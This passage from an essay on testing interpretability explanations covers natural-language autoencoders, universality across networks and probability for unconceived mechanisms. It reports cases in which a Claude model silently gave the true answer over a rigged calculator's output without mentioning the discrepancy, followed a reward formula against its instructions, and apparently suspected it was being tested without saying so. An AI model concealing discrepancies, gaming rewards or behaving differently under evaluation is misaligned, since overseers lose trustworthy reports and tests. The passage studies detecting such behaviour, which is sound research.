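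Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviours suitable for the test. Each had to occur in at least 30% of responses, and language-model judges removed cases whose cause seemed vague or whose results didn't replicate. The tools provided no improvement without these filters either. But an unprecedented behaviour may be rare, or may have no single cause in the prompt that researchers can edit. One of their examples of a cause that can't be cleanly tested this way is a model's unverbalised suspicion that a conversation is a test. They regard the tools' failure on these easier cases as a bad sign for harder ones.

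Good predictions also don't require access to the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. A model that predicts itself accurately may therefore have learned patterns in its behaviour from the training data, as a different model could.

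### Turning activations into English and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* counts a description of an activation as good if another model can accurately reconstruct the activation from it, because nobody has a correct description to compare it with. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor succeeds.

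Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation).

The result is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this test is the wrong kind. They imagine a description with two parts: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. A false account of what the activation does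 could therefore score as well as a true one.

Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this objection. Their descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had read, such as naming a king who did not appear in it. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on a related subject also helped. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although one would expect it to fall if reconstruction strongly rewarded truth. Claims about general themes, and claims that recurred at several points in a text, were more reliable. But these checks tested only claims about the text, which anyone can read, and not claims about what the model was doing with it.

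### Checks that don't depend on the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction alone, and recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses. In their best-known case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model began to write in it.

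The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This was a fairly severe test, because most false explanations would not have led them to this particular error in the data, though its severity depends on how common such errors are in large training datasets. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show more directly whether they caused the problem. Even then, the explanation would cover where the behaviour came from, but not how the model's components produced it.

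Another case comes closer to identifying a mechanism. Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more to its answer than the calculator's result did. If the model had not calculated the answer in advance, those features should have been inactive.

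The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

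This test is better than a similar one in which researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time. That edit specified the word they hoped to see, so it might just have promoted that word. The edit about penalties didn't specify that the model should choose odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the result connects the activation with the choice, but deny that it shows the activation is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions might respond in the same way. Their caution is reasonable, but for many purposes it may be enough to know that the activation carries information about rewards and affects the answer.

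Karvonen and colleagues asked how much the descriptions had contributed to these discoveries. They told two Claude models, whose training data predated the study, about four of the behaviours but not their causes. Each model made five guesses in each of ten runs. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six runs. The descriptions may therefore have been less necessary than they seemed, although people who already know a cause can easily hint at it when they describe its effect. Either way, the source of a hypothesis doesn't affect how severe its later tests were.

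### When there is nothing to check against

Independent checks are hardest to find for some of the explanations that matter most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so they checked whether the descriptions mentioned tests more often in situations that should arouse suspicion. Such mentions were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

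Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely registered artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations, which supports their objection. The measure can evidently respond to conversation about tests as well as to the suspicion of being tested.

A more severe test would distinguish recognising a benchmark format from believing that a test is under way. For example, a student might paste in a worksheet that looks like a benchmark, with enough context to show that a real person needs help. A feature for benchmark formats should then be active, but the model should have little suspicion that it is being tested. If the descriptions still attributed that belief to the model, they would probably be wrong.

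Šekrst and Geld recommend separating claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and labelling the second kind as hypotheses until they pass an intervention. A researcher could edit a claim of the second kind and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

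The table shows which mistakes each test can reveal when the mechanism is unfamiliar.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same analysis on a null model | The result comes only from the method, the text or the network's design | A different learned mechanism gives the same result |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | The explanation fits only the inputs that suggested it | A rival makes the same predictions, or the predictor merely accompanies the cause |
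| Discovering a planted behaviour | The tool can't find even a behaviour that researchers put there | The tool fails on behaviour that nobody planted |
| Editing a real prompt, as in CHIVE | The edited part of the prompt made no difference | Several internal mechanisms respond to the edit in the same way |
| Reconstructing an activation from its description | The description carries too little information to identify the activation | The description is wrong about what the activation does |
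| Steering with an edited description | The activation has no influence on the behaviour | Another description of the activation predicts the same change |

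## What can known mechanisms tell us about unknown ones?

Past cases can be evidence about a mechanism nobody has seen before if they show how mechanisms in general vary. Hume thought people needed experience of the same kind of cause with the same kind of effect, but a 1955 example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggests a way around this requirement.

### Marbles from a new bag

Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. By itself, one marble would be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but after seeing the earlier bags, they can reasonably conclude that all the marbles in this one are black. They are relying on what Goodman called an overhypothesis, in this case the more general hypothesis that every bag in the stack contains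 marbles of a single colour.

Now suppose the marble is green, a colour that none of the earlier bags contained. Someone who has learned that each bag contains a single colour will expect the other marbles to be green too, but someone who has learned that each bag is either all black or all white won't know what to expect. Both overhypotheses fit the earlier bags equally well, but only the first helps predict what else is in a bag when the colour is new.

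Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how someone could learn an overhypothesis from experience. Their model estimates the proportion of colours in each bag and, at the same time, a number α that describes bags in general. When α is small, most bags contain nearly one colour. When it is large, each bag has about the same mixture as the whole stack. If half the marbles in the stack are black and the first marble from a new bag is black, the probability that the next one is black is

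(1 + α/2) / (1 + α).

Before the model has data from any bags, its estimate of α is about 1, which gives a 75% probability that a second marble will match the first. If data from uniform bags lower the estimate to 0.02, that probability rises to 99%, and drawing one marble is then almost as informative as emptying the bag.

The model also implies that how one collects the experience matters. Suppose someone can draw 64 marbles in total. If they draw one from each of 64 bags, they learn nothing about whether bags are uniform, because they never see two marbles from the same bag. If they draw 32 from each of two bags, they learn a lot about those two but little about bags in general. Drawing two from each of 32 bags works best.

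Learning of this kind still starts from assumptions. Kemp and colleagues fix the model's initial expectations about α. They also allow for colours and shapes that aren't in the model's data, and assume it can recognise a new shape as a shape. The inference about the new bag works only if that bag belongs to the same group as the others.

### What the bags correspond to

For neural networks, a bag could stand for a behaviour, each marble for a separately trained network that shows it, and the marble's colour for the mechanism that network uses. Suppose that for each of many earlier behaviours, all the networks that showed it turned out to use the same mechanism. If a researcher then finds an unfamiliar mechanism behind a new behaviour in one network, they have good reason to expect it in other networks that show the behaviour. But they still have to identify the mechanism in at least one network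 by experiment, just as nobody could have predicted green before drawing the first marble.

Other overhypotheses can help before the first experiment. For example, the claim that networks encode information linearly narrows the search without specifying what a network encodes.

The hypothesis that the bags are uniform corresponds to universality, the claim that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a weak version, in which networks converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation but may encode them differently. It finds support for this version in features, circuits and attention patterns that recur across models. If networks also shared internal representations, researchers could transfer more detailed findings from one to another.

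In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) observes that circuit researchers usually study one behaviour in one model at a time. This is like drawing one marble from each bag. Researchers learn little about universality from such studies, however many they complete, until they examine the same behaviour in a second network.

### Do separately trained networks share mechanisms?

The simplest comparison is between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of several small language models. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of every other copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity was lower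 for longer prompts, and weight decay raised it substantially. In the deeper layers, the heads that varied most between copies also tended to matter more than others in the same layer. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar head in a middle layer therefore can't assume that a retrained copy would have a similar one.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models, each with about a billion active weights, on four tasks. One was to complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary". Xu ablated groups of heads that attend in characteristic ways, including the name movers and the heads that suppress the repeated name. The table shows how the ablations changed the percentage of prompts on which the model's first choice was correct.

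| Heads ablated | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Those that suppress the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different group. Across all four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations had both the same main cause and a similar effect.

This is weaker evidence against universality at the level of heads than it looks. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone slightly improved its answers, whereas ablating them together with the suppressing heads lowered its score by 53 points and made it favour the wrong name. Pythia therefore used the same types of head, but with the work divided differently among them. Xu also found that GPT-2 small favoured the right name only 57% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced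 in the same model, so some of the results may depend on details of the set-up.

Wilam's own study compared how two code-writing models, Qwen and DeepSeek, process 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, it measured the share of the construct's neurons that respond to the construct itself and not just to its keyword. The constructs ranked similarly in both models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this specialised processing was concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. If these two models are representative, a researcher can partly predict which constructs will have their own circuitry in a new model, but has to search again for where it is.

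Circuits with different components can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and Niu (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in structure, but those found for common tokens largely worked for rare ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one frequency range could also replace those from another. Rai and colleagues found the opposite in their seven pairs of task variants, where neither variant's circuit worked on the other.

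According to research cited in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), similar algorithms also recur across the sizes and training stages of a model, even though the components involved vary. The networks that add by different methods, once the best-known counterexample to universality, may have more in common than first appeared.

### Converging representations

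In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text. Researchers test it by giving one model pictures and another the matching captions, then comparing how the two models arrange these items.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models look more alike partly because of how similarity is measured. Some similarity scores rise with the number of neurons even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measured how much similarity remained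 when they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After the correction, the models' overall arrangements of the items no longer became clearly more alike as the models grew, but the models still agreed on which items were each other's nearest neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, correcting the best match turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward trend of −0.85, but the correction did not reverse the trend when they compared fixed layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for agreement beyond near neighbours by linking all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that models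 shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result.

Even complete convergence wouldn't establish that networks share mechanisms. Two networks can both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to cars and still use that information in different ways.

### When is a class of mechanisms a causal kind?

A class of mechanisms is a causal kind if researchers can expect what they learn about some members to hold for others. The members must therefore have more in common than the features used to group them. One way to check is to discover something new about one member and see whether it holds for the rest. Bayat Makou and Niu carried out a practical version of this test when they examined whether a circuit found in one case works in another and whether the activations are interchangeable.

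The answer can depend on what we want to infer. Networks that add by arranging numbers in circles all need several frequencies, but they don't all make the same errors. These networks are therefore a causal kind for some predictions but not for others.

Features from sparse autoencoders are a doubtful basis for kinds, because the list of features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 92% of features had a match in a second autoencoder when the dictionary held 512 features, but only 55% did when it held 32,768.

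In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, which makes this instability less damaging. The other features have little effect individually and seem to be different ways of dividing up the same small groups of directions. Such a group might be a better candidate for a kind than any one feature in it.

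Kinds may also differ in how uniform their members are. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to learn such differences without a preset number of kinds. After two examples from each of four categories, the model had sorted the categories into solid objects, whose members share a shape, and substances, whose members share a material. Researchers may similarly need one overhypothesis for heads in early layers, which recur reliably, and another for heads in middle layers, which don't.

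### The best of a bad lot

Suppose researchers have several explanations of the unexplained digits, and one accounts for the evidence much better than the others. Many philosophers think it is reasonable to accept the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that we can only compare the explanations somebody has proposed, so our choice may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, we also need a reason to think that the truth is probably among those we compared. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, add that we would need such a reason even if the best of all *possible* explanations were always true.

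In 2023, for example, someone could have asked whether small networks that combine rearrangements work by matrices or by cosets. Better evidence for one account over the other would not have revealed the geometric structure that both left out.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* divides the replies into those that change the rule of inference and those that reject the objection. One reply of the second kind is that any form of inference can go wrong if it starts from poor material, so this isn't a special fault of choosing the best explanation. Even if this is true, it doesn't help a researcher tell whether the material is poor.

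In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) changes the rule so that we may infer the best explanation only once we have certain justified beliefs about all the *easily available* explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This advice is sensible and fits the distinction between explanations worth investigating and those worth believing. It is hardest to follow for unfamiliar mechanisms, where the true explanation may not be easily available to anyone.

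Stathis Psillos replied that scientists' background knowledge usually narrows the possibilities to a few. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds this unconvincing. It does seem too optimistic for trained networks, since many mechanisms remain possible even when we know how a network is built and trained. Iranzo holds that the justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals. But the test results for the coset account looked like much better evidence until somebody repeated the tests on networks that couldn't use cosets.

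In 2006, Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory available while failing to think of serious alternatives that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. For example, astronomers in 1859 could not have weighed Vulcan against general relativity, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concluded that present-day scientists are probably in the same position. Critics reply that such cases don't establish that scientists generally miss the relevant alternatives. Researchers who study small networks have often found the missing alternative within a year or so, because they could retrain the networks and inspect every weight. Their success is less reassuring for large language models, where an overlooked mechanism would be harder to notice.

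### Giving the unknown a probability

One way to account for explanations that nobody has proposed is to add a catch-all hypothesis that the true explanation is none of those proposed so far. Philosophers use this hypothesis to model how theories are gradually eliminated. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* does this, following Abner Shimony's 1970 work.

Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the digits are notes the model uses later, 0.3 to the hypothesis that they are a useless habit left over from training, and 0.2 to the catch-all. The researcher changes a digit, and the rest of the answer changes. This result had a probability of 0.9 if the digits are notes and 0.1 if they are a habit. If it had a probability of 0.05 under the catch-all, Bayes' theorem gives the notes hypothesis

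(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.49 ≈ 0.92.

The conclusion depends heavily on that last likelihood:

| Probability of the result under the catch-all | Notes | Habit | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 5% | 27% |

In every row, notes are 15 times as probable as habit. The experiment settles how the two named hypotheses compare, but not how probable either is.

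The catch-all makes no prediction of its own, so its likelihood is hard to set. That likelihood is an average over every mechanism nobody has thought of, weighted by how plausible each would be. Probabilities must add up to one over all the possibilities, but the statistician George Barnard thought we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data (*The “catch-all” factor*, 2015, reprinted from a discussion published in 1962). A cautious researcher can therefore leave out the final probabilities and report only that the result was nine times as probable if the digits are notes as if they are a habit.

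Ignoring unproposed mechanisms can distort how strongly evidence seems to support a theory, even if those mechanisms are all improbable. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) examine this problem in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. Suppose a theory has two rivals, one with a prior probability of 0.49 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.001, and another with a prior of only 0.01 that gives it 0.9. Ignoring the second rival hardly changes the prior probability that the theory is false, which drops from 0.50 to 0.49. But the probability of the evidence if the theory is false drops from about 0.019 to 0.001, so the evidence seems to favour the theory about 19 times more strongly than it does.

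Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing likelihood by experiment. If they change digits in several models that they know don't use the digits as notes, and the answers change half the time, then 0.5 is a more reasonable estimate than 0.05. This is another use for null models, although they may not resemble the true mechanism.

Even if every unproposed mechanism made the result certain, the notes hypothesis would still have a probability of 0.45/0.68, or 66%. But this minimum depends on the researcher's starting probability of 0.2 for the catch-all. If they had given it 0.6 and reduced the others in proportion, a catch-all likelihood of 0.5 would leave the notes hypothesis at only 42%. Can experience provide a better starting figure than a guess?

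### Mechanisms as species

Naturalists in unfamiliar country have a similar problem. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, describes how someone expecting crows might come across a giant panda, whose existence they had never suspected. They couldn't have assigned a probability to pandas beforehand, but they could have judged how likely they were to meet *some* new species, since a place where many species have already been found is likely to have more. Schipper, in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, makes the same distinction for decision-makers, who can have beliefs about how often novelty will occur without beliefs about which new thing they will meet.

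In 1838, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed reserving some probability for species not yet observed. If no species were known beforehand, his rule gives a chance of 1/(*N* + 1) that the next observation after the first *N* is of a new species. Zabell shows that this rule follows from a natural mathematical model of ignorance about species, so it is less arbitrary than it looks. But the chance depends only on the number of observations. After 40, it is 1/41, or about 2%, whether they included two species or thirty.

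Alan Turing realised, while breaking codes during the Second World War, that it is informative to count how many species have appeared exactly once. His assistant I. J. Good published the resulting method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new species is

number of species seen exactly once / total number of observations.

Suppose researchers have explained 40 behaviours, and 10 of these have a mechanism that explains no other behaviour on the list. The estimated chance that the next behaviour has a new kind of mechanism is then 10/40, or 0.25. This is because, if the researchers set aside each behaviour in turn and compared its mechanism with those of the other 39, they would find a new mechanism in 10 of the 40 cases.

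The estimate depends on what counts as the same mechanism. If six of the ten were variants of mechanisms elsewhere on the list, the estimate would fall to 4/40, or 0.1. Bayat Makou and Niu's 75 circuits might count as dozens of new mechanisms if classified by structure, but as only one if classified by what they compute. Researchers therefore have to identify causal kinds before they can count them. A mechanism seen only once is an uncertain case anyway. Zabell notes that Richard Price, who published Bayes's work on probability, pointed out that the first appearance of an event shows only that it can happen, not that it will recur.

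### A catalogue of the tractable

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the earlier behaviours and the next one are random draws from the same source, but researchers don't pick behaviours at random. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* notes that most circuit research uses models with around 8 billion weights or fewer. Bali and colleagues complain that researchers often analyse single attention heads without showing that they are representative, which amounts to cherry-picking. Researchers also prefer tasks with short prompts and clear right answers, and the earlier behaviours include only those that somebody managed to explain.

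This probably makes the estimate too low, because behaviours with unfamiliar mechanisms are harder to explain. Suppose researchers had attempted 60 behaviours and failed on 20, and 15 of those 20 each had a mechanism that appeared nowhere else. The correct estimate would then be 25/60, or about 0.42, but nobody could calculate it from a list of successes. Publication may also bias the estimate upwards, since a surprising mechanism is easier to publish than another example of a familiar one.

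Unprecedented behaviours are especially unlike those in the catalogue, because researchers single them out for not belonging to any type whose cause they know. Their mechanisms may still be familiar, since models can produce strange behaviour by ordinary means, but the rate at which other behaviours have familiar mechanisms is a doubtful guide to how often these do.

The chance of a new kind of mechanism is also not the same as the prior probability of the catch-all. Someone may already have proposed a mechanism for this behaviour that is missing from the catalogue, or everyone may have overlooked a familiar one. Researchers could measure how often they overlook the right explanation by listing their hypotheses before each investigation and recording whether the eventual explanation was on the list. If they also chose behaviours at random and published their failures, the resulting rate would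 bear directly on the catch-all, at least for behaviours like those sampled.
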